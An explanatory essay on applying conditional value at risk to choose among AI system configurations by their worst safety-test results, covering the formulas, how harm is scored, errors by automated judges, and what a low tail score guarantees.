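# Conditional value at risk: choosing AI systems by their worst safety results instead of their average

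## What conditional value at risk measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fixed fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. Banks and insurers use it to describe how much money a portfolio loses when things go badly. But the definition needs only a list of outcomes and a number for how bad each one was, and safety tests of AI systems can supply both.

In AI safety, the task is usually to choose which of several configurations of a system to deploy. The configurations may be different models, or one model with different prompts, policies, thresholds or settings. The developer runs each one on the same safety tests and gives every result a loss, or harm score, which is higher when the behaviour is worse. This produces hundreds or thousands of scores per configuration. To rank the configurations, the developer has to reduce each one's scores to a single number,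 and the obvious choice is the average.

Suppose that policy A has a loss of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a loss of 100 in the other ten, while policy B has a loss of 12 in every episode. A has the lower average loss, at 10 compared with 12. But in the worst tenth of each policy's episodes, A's average loss is 100 and B's is still 12, so B does better by that measure. Which ranking is more useful depends on the kind of loss. When losses are small and add up, like minutes of wasted staff time, the total matters, and the average tracks it. When a loss of 100 stands for a wiped database or usable instructions for a weapon, ninety harmless episodes do not make up for the other ten, so the developer has a reason to look at the tail, meaning the bad end of the distribution.

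### Two formulas for the same number

L is the loss in a randomly drawn case, and α (alpha) is the tail share, the fraction of worst cases included in the average. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that L exceeds in at most a share α of cases, and it marks where the tail begins. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of L over the worst share α of cases. If L has a continuous distribution, meaning that no single value has a positive probability, CVaR is the average of all losses beyond VaR.

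A definition that works for every kind of loss goes through the quantiles. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, express CVaR (under the name in their title) as the average of VaR over all tail shares from 0 up to α. With losses counted as positive numbers, that is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

For policy A, VaR(u) is 100 for u below 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.2, the integral is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so CVaR is 10/0.2 = 50. Averaging the ten bad episodes with ten harmless ones gives the same result.

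Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a second formula, which looks less natural:

CVaR(α) = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)⁺] / α }

Here η (eta) is a trial threshold, E is the average over all cases, and (L − η)⁺ is the amount by which the loss overshoots the threshold, or zero if it does not. Raising η by a small step increases the first term by that step and reduces the second by the step times P(L > η)/α, because only the cases above η have their overshoot reduced. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a share α of cases lies above η, so its minimum is at VaR. For a smooth loss, the sum there equals VaR plus the average overshoot within the tail, which is CVaR.

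We can check this with Policy A at α = 0.1. The expression equals 0 + 10/0.1 = 100 at η = 0, 50 + 5/0.1 = 100 at η = 50, and 120 at η = 120. Its minimum is 100, which it reaches at every η from 0 to 100. By convention, VaR is the lowest of these η values, which is 0 here.

A developer with adjustable settings can minimise the formula over the settings and η together, without finding VaR first. If the loss is a convex function of the settings, the joint problem is also convex and has no false local minima. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the method with portfolios in mind and tried it on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks, where the calculation reduces to linear programming. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee against false local minima does not apply if someone trains a model this way. A developer with eight finished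 configurations does not need this optimisation, because sorting each one's results is enough.

### Computing it from test results

The plug-in estimate is the CVaR of the test sample. Acerbi and Tasche compute it by averaging the worst α × n of the n results, with α × n rounded down to a whole number. With 200 tests and α = 0.05, this is the average of the ten worst results. The exact values of the other 190 don't affect the estimate as long as they stay outside the worst ten, so it usually has a larger sampling error than the plain average.

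When α × n is not a whole number, rounding it makes little difference in large samples, but CVaR can be calculated exactly by counting one result fractionally. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, illustrate this with six equally likely losses. If the tail is one third of the cases, CVaR is the average of the two worst. If the tail is five twelfths, it contains two and a half cases, so the two worst each get a weight of 2/5 and the third worst gets 1/5. For losses of 0, 0, 10, 20, 40 and 90, CVaR is 65 with the first tail and 56 with the second.

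Tied scores need more care, and they are common in safety tests because the judge (the model or classifier that assigns the harm scores) often has only a few grades to choose from. Suppose that out of 100 results three score 5, seventeen score 3 and eighty score 0, and take α = 0.05. The worst five results are the three 5s and two of the 3s, so CVaR is 21/5 = 4.2. A programmer who codes the definition as "average everything at or above the threshold" includes all seventeen 3s and gets 3.3, while one who codes "average everything above the threshold" gets 5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call these two versions lower and upper CVaR, and show that the true value can lie strictly between them when the threshold score has nonzero probability. The lower version is the mistake to watch for, because it makes a configuration look safer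 than it is.

### Between the average and the maximum

At α = 1 the tail is the whole sample and CVaR is the mean. As α shrinks CVaR can only rise or stay where it is, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove, and as α goes to 0 it approaches the largest possible loss. For the two policies above:

| Tail share α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of B |
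|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | – | 10 | – | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 12 |

Policy A has the lower CVaR only when α is above about 0.83. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much weight the worst results deserve, and a different α can reverse a ranking.

CVaR is often loosely called the "worst case", which strictly means the maximum loss. CVaR equals the maximum only when the single highest loss makes up the entire tail, which in 100 tests with distinct results requires an α of 0.01 or less. At α = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, CVaR is the average of the 100 highest losses, and the worst of them may be far above that average. The phrase fits better when CVaR is interpreted as the highest average that can be reached by reweighting the cases within a fixed limit.

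### What VaR misses

VaR is older and easier to explain than CVaR, but it can hide severe failures. In the table, policy A fails badly one time in ten, yet at α = 0.1 its VaR is 0 and B's is 12, so A looks better than B by a wider margin than it does on the average. A slightly lower α raises A's VaR from 0 to 100. CVaR has no such jumps, since Acerbi and Tasche show that it is continuous in α for any distribution of losses. They also point out that the sample estimate of VaR does not converge in cases like this one. As the sample of episodes from policy A grows, the estimate keeps switching between 0 and 100, depending on whether slightly fewer or slightly more than a tenth of the episodes went wrong, while the plug-in estimate of CVaR converges to 100.

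The other reason is that VaR marks where the tail starts but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. Suppose that, over 100 episodes each, configuration C has a loss of 20 in ten episodes, and D has a loss of 20 in six and 100 in four. All other episodes have no loss. At α = 0.05, both have a VaR of 20, but their CVaRs are 20 and 84. Multiplying D's four worst losses by a thousand would not change its VaR.

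Sarykalin and colleagues partly defend VaR for ignoring the size of losses beyond its threshold. VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and if the extreme losses are badly modelled, a measure that ignores them may perform better on new data. This objection has some force in AI testing when most of a judge's top scores are mistakes, but it is more a reason to fix the scoring than to use VaR. If the tests are run because of severe failures, a measure that can give the same result for a loss of 20 as for a loss of 100,000 is the wrong one to select by.

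For some distributions, it doesn't matter which measure is used. If losses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, VaR and CVaR each equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that, in this case, minimising CVaR, VaR or the variance picks the same portfolio among those with the same expected return. The measures can lead to different choices when the distribution is lopsided or lumpy, as it is for harm scores with many zeros and a few large values.

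### Coherence

The technical charge against VaR is that it is not a coherent measure of risk. Coherence is a set of four requirements. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one configuration never costs more than another in any case, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
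- Subadditivity: the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last of these. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 0.04, and α is 0.05. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance of losing 100 on the pair is 8%, so the pair's VaR is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, well under the sum of 160. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent with two tools that each cause a serious failure in 4% of sessions, but never in the same session. A developer who uses VaR to check each tool separately approves both and ships an agent that fails in 8% of sessions.

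Coherence should probably count for less in choosing a configuration than its prominence in the finance literature suggests. Subadditivity matters when losses add across parts, as with the two tools, but a developer who compares whole systems on the same tests may never add losses. Coherence also doesn't distinguish CVaR from the mean and the maximum, which are coherent too. The requirement that matters in a selection is monotonicity, which means that a configuration that is never worse than another must not get a worse score. VaR satisfies it. The average plus some multiple of the standard deviation, a popular alternative, does not, and Sarykalin and colleagues list it as incoherent for this reason. For example, one configuration might always have a loss of 10, while another has a loss of 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The second is never worse, but with a multiple of two it scores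 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 against 10, so the first would be chosen.

### Origin, and a warning about notation

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced the requirements in 1997 and published them in full in 1999 as *Coherent Measures of Risk*. Banks and their regulators had settled on VaR by then and did not change their practice for some years. Acerbi and Tasche complained in 2001 that, to their knowledge, no risk management textbook mentioned that VaR was not coherent. They attributed this neglect to the lack of a coherent measure as simple and widely applicable as VaR.

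Two lines of research led to CVaR, which filled that gap. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed it through optimisation. Their first paper, published in a journal in 2000, assumed smooth loss distributions, and their 2002 paper dropped that assumption. Acerbi and Tasche started from the average loss in the worst cases, which they called expected shortfall, and proved in 2002 that it is identical to CVaR. In its market-risk standard of January 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards for banks, replaced VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5%.

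Because of this double origin, conventions differ between papers. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the tail share, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%, and their variable is profit, so low values are bad. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper, α is the confidence level, which is one minus the tail share, so the same tail has α = 0.95. In their first paper, the confidence level is β, and α is the threshold written above as η. Work on AI uses both conventions, and some papers write CVaR95 for the worst 5%. Here α is always the tail share and a higher loss is always worse. Mixing up the conventions is easy to miss because the wrong number looks plausible. Someone who reads α = 0.95 as a tail share would average the worst 95% of policy A's episodes and report 10.5, which is close to the ordinary mean, instead of 100, the average for the worst 5%.

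## Scoring harm so that there is a tail to measure

The examples so far began with a list of losses. In practice, the developer has to make that list by deciding what answers the judge can give, what number each answer gets, what counts as one case, and how to combine different kinds of harm. Any of these decisions can change which configuration has the lower CVaR, and one very common decision makes CVaR no more informative than the average.

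### Pass/fail scores

The common decision is to score every output as either safe (0) or unsafe (1). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this single safe/unsafe distinction as typical of safety evaluations. Suppose a configuration fails in a share p of cases. Its VaR(u) is 1 for every u below p and 0 from there on, so the integral formula gives

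CVaR(α) = (1/α) × min(p, α) = min(p/α, 1)

If each failure scores 1 and every other result scores 0, then at α = 0.05, failure rates of 1% and 2% give CVaRs of 0.2 and 0.4, which are the failure rates multiplied by 20. Failure rates of 6% and 30% both give 1, because failures fill the whole tail. CVaR therefore ranks configurations in the same order as the average up to a failure rate of α, and gives them all the same score above that.

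The earlier comparison of policies A and B is consistent with this, even though A's losses were all 0 or 100, because B had a loss of 12 in every episode. A pass/fail judge could not record that loss and would have to either pass all of B's episodes or fail all of them.

Researchers found the same result for classifiers. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies a worst-case error rate, in which an adversary reweights the examples, within a fixed limit, to make a classifier look as bad as possible. It proves that, when each prediction is simply right or wrong, this worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 1 are tied. A developer who chooses settings by the worst-case error therefore gets the settings with the lowest ordinary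 error. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof for CVaR itself, using the formula above.

Grading failures by severity gives the scores a tail that CVaR can measure. Suppose configuration E commits a minor breach, scored 0.1, in 30% of cases, and configuration F commits a severe one, scored 1, in 2% of cases.

| Score (α = 0.05) | E | F |
|---|---|---|
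| Pass/fail, average | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass/fail, CVaR | 1 | 0.4 |
| Graded, average | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Graded, CVaR | 0.1 | 0.4 |

E scores better only on the graded CVaR. A simpler way to reach the same answer is to count only severe breaches. E then has a failure rate of 0 and F has one of 2%, so the developer doesn't need CVaR. If only one kind of failure matters and everyone agrees on what it is, a strict pass/fail test with an ordinary average is probably better. CVaR is more useful when failures vary in severity and no single cut-off separates the tolerable ones from the rest.

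### The severity scale

E's advantage over F depends on scoring a minor breach at 0.1. E's tail consists entirely of minor breaches, so its CVaR equals that score. If a minor breach scored 0.5, E's CVaR would be 0.5 and F would be better with 0.4. Evaluators therefore need to decide how bad a minor breach is relative to a severe one before they can rank the two systems.

VaR is less sensitive to this. It picks out one result, and any change of scale that keeps the results in order leaves that result in the same place. CVaR averages several results, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose two configurations each have two results in the tail, with harm h between 0 and 1. One common change of scale replaces h with −log(1 − h), which also rises with h but grows without limit as h approaches 1:

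| Two worst results | Average of h | Average of −log(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 and 0.9 | 0.475 | 1.18 |

The first configuration is worse on the plain scale and better on the logarithmic one, although every individual result keeps its rank.

The choice of scale can also decide a close comparison between real models. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported the worst 5% on both scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly worse than Qwen3-235B on the plain scale, at 0.971 against 0.967, but slightly better on the logarithmic scale, at 3.868 against 3.895. Sampling error could account for both gaps, so they are weak evidence about which model is safer.

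Abhishek and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because scores on the plain one crowd near its maximum of 1. Ten of the eleven models have a plain CVaR between 0.96 and 1, but the same ten range from about 3.5 to 8.4 on the logarithmic scale. Using that scale requires the strong assumption that going from 0.99 to 0.999 is as bad as going from 0 to 0.9, since each step adds 2.3. A judge probably can't tell 0.99 from 0.999. If it gives one prompt the higher score by mistake, the average over a tail of 45 prompts rises by 0.05, about twice the gap between Gemini and Qwen. The paper calls its scores "ordinally meaningful", which means that only their order can be trusted. That would be enough for VaR, but CVaR is an average, so it also depends on the size of the scores.

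A scale may also measure something other than harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, human annotators graded outputs on willingness to comply, from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. A set of instructions could therefore score 5 even if it would fail in practice. Complete answers to requests for a rude limerick and for a nerve agent would both score 5, so a tail full of 5s would not show which configuration is more dangerous. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that context matters too, since a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation and acceptable in a historical study.

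One way to set the scale is to ask the people responsible for a deployment how many minor breaches they would accept to avoid one severe breach. If they would accept ten but not eleven, a minor breach should score a tenth of a severe one. Their answers will be rough, so it makes sense to recompute the ranking with several plausible scales. Changing the scale cannot reverse the ranking of two configurations if, for every grade, one has no more results at or above that grade than the other. Its CVaR is then no higher on any scale that keeps the grades in order.

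### What counts as one case

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a developer who runs each prompt several times must decide whether to count each output or each prompt as one case. Suppose system G gives a harmful output one time in ten on every prompt, while system H always gives a harmful output on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others. With 100 prompts and ten outputs for each, both systems produce about 100 harmful outputs out of 1,000.

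| Summary | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all outputs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR over all outputs, α = 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over per-prompt averages, α = 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of prompts with a harmful output in ten tries | 0.65 | 0.1 |

The two systems have the same average score, and the same tail score when all 1,000 outputs are pooled and treated as separate cases. If the developer instead first averages the ten outputs for each prompt and then takes the worst 5% of prompts, G scores 0.1 and H scores 1.

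Zhai and colleagues use this kind of averaging to get around their own negative result. In their example, five classifiers each have an accuracy of 90%, and every input is misclassified by at most one of them. Each classifier has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. A system that picks one of the five at random for each input has the same accuracy, but its expected loss on any input is at most 0.2, so its CVaR is 0.2. They prove more generally that randomising never makes CVaR worse if the average error stays the same. This helps if the worry is that some inputs always go wrong. But each answer is still either right or wrong, and a tenth of the answers are still wrong, though the errors are spread over more inputs.

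Whether H is worse than G depends on who gets hurt. If H's bad prompts are all questions about one medicine, everyone who takes that medicine gets harmful advice every time, and the tail over prompts should reflect that. But the developer can find those questions and block them, which isn't possible with G. If the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, G is more dangerous, because ten tries produce a harmful output on 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for H. In that case, the loss for a prompt should be the loss of its worst output. Chen and colleagues score prompts this way for a different reason. Their method generates a set of candidate answers and lets the system return any answer that passes a filter, so they need a bound on the worst one.

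With only one output per prompt, G and H look the same whichever summary the developer uses. Abhishek and colleagues sampled one output per prompt. In their data, differences between prompts account for 25.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between models account for 13.9%. The rest comes from both chance and prompts that are hard for one model in particular, and separating the two would take repeated runs of each prompt.

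Too few runs per prompt can inflate CVaR. With only ten outputs per prompt, some of G's prompts will show three or four harmful outputs by luck, and these prompts make up the tail. If the test has many prompts, G's CVaR over per-prompt averages comes out at about 0.33 instead of 0.1. With 100 outputs per prompt, it is still about 0.17. If a developer tests one system ten times per prompt and another a hundred times, the difference between their CVaRs will partly reflect the number of runs.

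### Several kinds of harm

Most deployments have more than one way to go wrong. Suppose that in 100 episodes configuration J leaks private data five times and gives dangerous advice in five other episodes, with a loss of 60 each time. Configuration K does both in the same five episodes. At α = 0.05:

| CVaR of | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Each harm separately | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| The sum of the two harms | 60 | 120 |
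| The larger of the two harms | 60 | 60 |

Separate CVaRs cannot show that K's harms fall on the same people, and neither can the CVaR of the maximum, but the CVaR of the sum can. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the sum is now 60 for both J and K, while that of the maximum is 60 for J and 30 for K, because J causes harm in twice as many episodes.

The sum also counts four mild harms of 15 in one episode the same as one harm of 60, and if two metrics measure nearly the same thing under different names, it counts that thing twice. The maximum avoids double counting, but it treats an episode with losses of 60 and 55 like one with losses of 60 and 0. It also requires all the metrics to share a scale. Otherwise, the metric whose judge gives the highest harm scores determines every result.

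Keeping the harms separate avoids these problems but often doesn't settle which model is better. Abhishek and colleagues report the worst 5% for each of four kinds of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher CVaR than Qwen3-235B on bias (0.737 against 0.691) and ethics (0.558 against 0.537), but a lower one on fairness (0.609 against 0.620) and epistemic reliability, which covers false or unsupported claims (0.663 against 0.672). Choosing between them requires deciding how to weigh one harm against another. Adding the four CVaRs would not give the CVaR of the total, because each is an average over a different set of worst prompts. By subadditivity, the sum is an upper limit on the CVaR of the total, and the two are equal when the worst cases coincide, as they do for K.

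A developer who uses the sum can recover some of the lost detail by averaging each harm over the cases in the tail of the sum. These averages add up to the CVaR of the sum. In the *SHARP* data, bias makes up 43.5% of the tail for Llama 3.3 70B, while the largest part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tail, 32.7%, comes from epistemic reliability. So two models may need different repairs, even where a single number is enough to rank them.

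### When the judge is wrong

If a judge gives the highest harm score to 1% of harmless outputs, these false alarms fill a fifth of the tail at α = 0.05. If the other outputs score 0, the false alarms add 0.2 to CVaR, as much as a real failure rate of 1% would. When scores are graded, the average is much less sensitive to false alarms than CVaR is. For example, if every output of a configuration deserves a score of 0.1, its average and its CVaR should both be 0.1. False alarms on 1% of outputs raise the average to 0.109 and CVaR to 0.28.

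Measured false alarm rates are often well above 1%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks, compares labels from a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a human annotator's. When the agent worked without its memory, the judge flagged 35 of the 772 responses that the human considered safe, or 4.5%, and missed 4 of the 83 unsafe ones. With pass/fail scores and α = 0.05, a false alarm rate of 4.5% would give a perfectly harmless configuration a CVaR of 0.91. Any configuration with a real failure rate above about 0.5% would have a CVaR of 1, so the developer could not tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

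Such errors did not cancel out in this study, even though the same judge scored every configuration. When the agent used its memory, the judge wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe responses as unsafe (17%). Memory increased the share of unsafe responses from 10% to 21% according to the human labels and from 13% to 34% according to the judge, which nearly doubled the increase in percentage points.

Other judges err in the same direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a check of 500 outputs. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, reacting to sensitive topics even where the content was harmless, and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. Some judges err the other way. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect a model's safeguards, two human experts checked 270 outputs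 and found that the judge had passed 26 harmful ones, often harmful in subtle ways, and raised only ten false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compares several judges on the same material. Without worked examples, Fanar, an Arabic-centred language model, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms, while another judge raised more false alarms than it missed violations. A developer therefore can't treat a tail score as an upper or lower limit without checking the particular judge.

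CVaR understates the risk when the judge misses harms. If a configuration fails in 1% of cases and the judge misses half of the failures, CVaR at α = 0.05 falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Harms can also be lost because they are never graded. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter blocked it from grading some responses, disproportionately those that violated human rights. If the developer drops ungraded responses, those violations disappear from the tail and the configuration looks safer than it is.

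The most discouraging evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because it concerns the outputs that end up in the tail. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used one judge to pick out the outputs that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They tested four other safety judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs from this set, so guessing would be right half the time. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on direct requests to a larger Gemma model. Neither moving the threshold between safe and unsafe nor averaging the judges' scores helped much. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

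The chance-level accuracy was measured on a hard set of outputs. The set leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and includes many outputs that had already misled one judge. The four judges were also specialised classifiers that are now fairly old, and a current frontier model might do better. But a tail score selects outputs in a similar way. It ignores the easy cases and averages the outputs that a judge scores as most harmful, so the judge needs to be accurate on those outputs. A judge that agrees with humans on 95% of all outputs may still be wrong about half of the tail.

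Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on combining human and automated review, points out that a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. The difference can be large at the rates that matter for a tail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a judge labels every output correctly, but the annotator misses ten of the harmful ones. The judge then appears to have raised ten false alarms on 910 safe outputs, a rate of 1.1%. At α = 0.05, these apparent false alarms would seem to inflate CVaR by 0.22.

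Calibrating the judge against a sample of human ratings can correct for part of this, but the easiest safeguard is to read the tail. With 1,000 tests and α = 0.05, the tail is only 50 outputs per configuration. When a reader strikes out a false alarm, the next-worst output takes its place, so someone has to keep reading until all 50 scores in the tail are confirmed. Harm that the judge missed is harder to find because it sits among the 950 outputs with low scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged outputs because labelling the others would have used up its budget on obvious refusals. The only direct check is to read a random sample of the low-scoring outputs, and if one in 200 of them is harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful outputs about 60% of the time.

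## What a low tail score guarantees

If the judge scores every case correctly and the developer knows a configuration's true CVaR, not just an estimate from a limited number of tests, a low value limits how often severe failures can happen. It also limits how badly any sizeable group of users can fare, and how far the average loss can rise if the mix of cases changes after deployment. But these limits don't help much against sufficiently rare failures or persistent attackers.

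### How often severe failures can happen

If losses are never negative, then for any loss t above CVaR,

P(L ≥ t) ≤ α × CVaR(α) / t

To see why, let p be the share of cases with a loss of at least t. Since t is above CVaR, and CVaR is never below VaR, these cases all lie beyond VaR. By definition, at most a share α of cases lies beyond VaR, so these cases all fit inside the tail. They contribute at least p × t to the overall average loss. The whole tail contributes α × CVaR, and the rest of it cannot contribute less than zero, so p × t is at most α × CVaR. Dividing by t gives the bound.

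Policy B, with its constant loss of 12, has a CVaR of 12 at α = 0.05. A developer who knew only this number could conclude that a loss of 100 or more happens in at most 0.05 × 12/100 = 0.6% of episodes. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives a bound of 12/100 = 12%. The CVaR bound is never weaker, because the tail's contribution to the mean cannot exceed the mean itself. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) states that, for non-negative losses, CVaR lies between the mean and the mean divided by the tail share α.

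For policy A, the tail score gives the same bound as the mean because all of A's losses are inside the tail. At α = 0.2 its CVaR is 50, and both bounds limit the rate of losses of 100 to 10%, which is the true rate. According to *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010), Markov's inequality is exact for this shape, where every loss is either 0 or t. So nobody can improve on Markov's bound without knowing more than the mean.

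Knowing VaR as well as CVaR gives a tighter bound, α × (CVaR − VaR)/(t − VaR). Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, use the whole CVaR curve to find the tail share at which CVaR equals t, which they call the buffered probability of exceedance. The true probability of exceeding t is never higher than this, and *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), a paper on engineering design, describes the buffered version as more conservative.

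Their formulas for the exponential distribution, in which large losses become steadily rarer, show how much each piece of information is worth. With a mean loss of 1, the limits on the probability of a loss of 10 or more are:

| What the developer knows | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| The mean (1) | 10% |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 (4.0) | 2.0% |
| CVaR and VaR at α = 0.05 (4.0 and 3.0) | 0.7% |
| CVaR at every α | 0.012% |
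| The full distribution | 0.0045% (exact) |

The bound from the single tail score is five times tighter than the one from the mean, but it still overstates the true rate by a factor of more than 400. The bound is also useful only when CVaR is some way below the losses that matter. Most of the models that Abhishek and colleagues tested had CVaRs close to the maximum score of 1, so the bound guarantees only that the maximum score occurs in at most about 5% of cases.

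### Groups that nobody has identified

If a group makes up at least a share α of cases, its average loss is at most CVaR(α). A group with share g cannot have a higher average loss than the worst share g of all cases, whose average loss is CVaR(g). Since g is at least α, CVaR(g) is at most CVaR(α).

If CVaR is 12 at α = 0.05, no group that makes up at least 5% of cases can average more than 12, whether it is defined by age, language or both. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's age or language for this to hold. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies the problem of unknown group membership in services such as speech recognition, which often do worse on minority accents but don't record who has one. It proves a similar bound with a different limit on the reweighting, based on the chi-square distance between distributions.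 *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the CVaR version and shows that, when α is the smallest group's share, it is at least as tight as the chi-square bound.

The bound can still be very loose. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their bound is tighter when losses differ more between groups than within them, and the same applies here. System G from the previous section fails one time in ten on every prompt. Its worst 5% of outputs are all failures, so its CVaR over all outputs is 1. But the failures are spread evenly across prompts, so every group of prompts has an average loss of 0.1.

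*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) deals with this by choosing the attributes that can define a group, such as age and race, estimating the average loss for each combination of attributes, and taking the CVaR of those averages. Chance failures no longer inflate the score, but a low score protects only groups that the chosen attributes can describe. One example uses models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about 5% of the data, which suggested a tail share of 5%. At that share, the models' prediction loss was up to six times the average.

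A developer can also run the calculation backwards by setting the highest acceptable average loss for any group, then finding the smallest tail share at which CVaR stays within that limit. For policy A and a limit of 50, that share is 0.2, so the developer can promise an average loss of at most 50 to any group that makes up a fifth of cases.

A low CVaR guarantees less for a group whose share of cases, g, is smaller than α. If losses are non-negative, the group's average loss is at most α × CVaR/g, because its losses cannot add up to more than those of the whole tail. When CVaR is 12 at α = 0.05, a group with 1% of cases could average up to 60, and one with 0.1% could average up to 600.

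### Changes in the mix of cases

The group guarantee is a special case of a broader one. Averaging over only a group with share g multiplies the probability of each of its cases by 1/g and drops all other cases. CVaR(α) is the highest average loss over all reweightings that multiply no case's probability by more than 1/α. Researchers call this the distributionally robust form of CVaR because it covers a set of distributions around the one in the tests.

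The proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Let w be the factor by which a reweighting multiplies the probability of a case. It lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. For any threshold η,

E[wL] = η + E[w(L − η)] ≤ η + E[(L − η)⁺] / α

The inequality holds because dropping the cases below η can only raise the sum, and no remaining case has a factor above 1/α. The minimum of the right-hand side over η is CVaR, so no permitted reweighting can raise the average above CVaR. Giving the worst share α of cases a factor of 1/α and the others a factor of 0 makes the average equal to CVaR. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, identifies this worst reweighting as the original distribution restricted to the failures. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the permitted reweightings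 are the subpopulations with a share of at least α, so CVaR gives both guarantees.

Suppose that an assistant has four kinds of user. At α = 0.1, no kind can become more than ten times as common as in the tests:

| Kind of user | Share in the tests | Average loss | Highest permitted share | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 60% | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Programmers | 25% | 4 | 100% | 0% |
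| Patients | 10% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| People in crisis | 5% | 50 | 50% | 50% |

The average loss in the tests is 6.7. In the worst permitted mix, half the users are people in crisis, the most the limit allows, and the other half are patients, so the CVaR of the four averages is (50 + 20)/2 = 35. If, after launch, people in crisis, patients and programmers each make up 20% of users and office staff make up 40%, the average loss rises to 15.6, more than double the test result but well below 35. If the assistant instead becomes a crisis line, with 80% of its users in crisis and the rest patients, the average loss is 44. The guarantee no longer applies because the share of people in crisis has grown sixteenfold, which is more than the limit allows.

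The calculation assumes that the average loss for each kind of user stays fixed. If people in crisis start sending longer and more desperate messages, their average loss could rise above 50 without any change in the mix of users. Taking the CVaR over individual cases would also cover some of these changes, as long as the tests included similar messages, but it would give a higher and less informative number.

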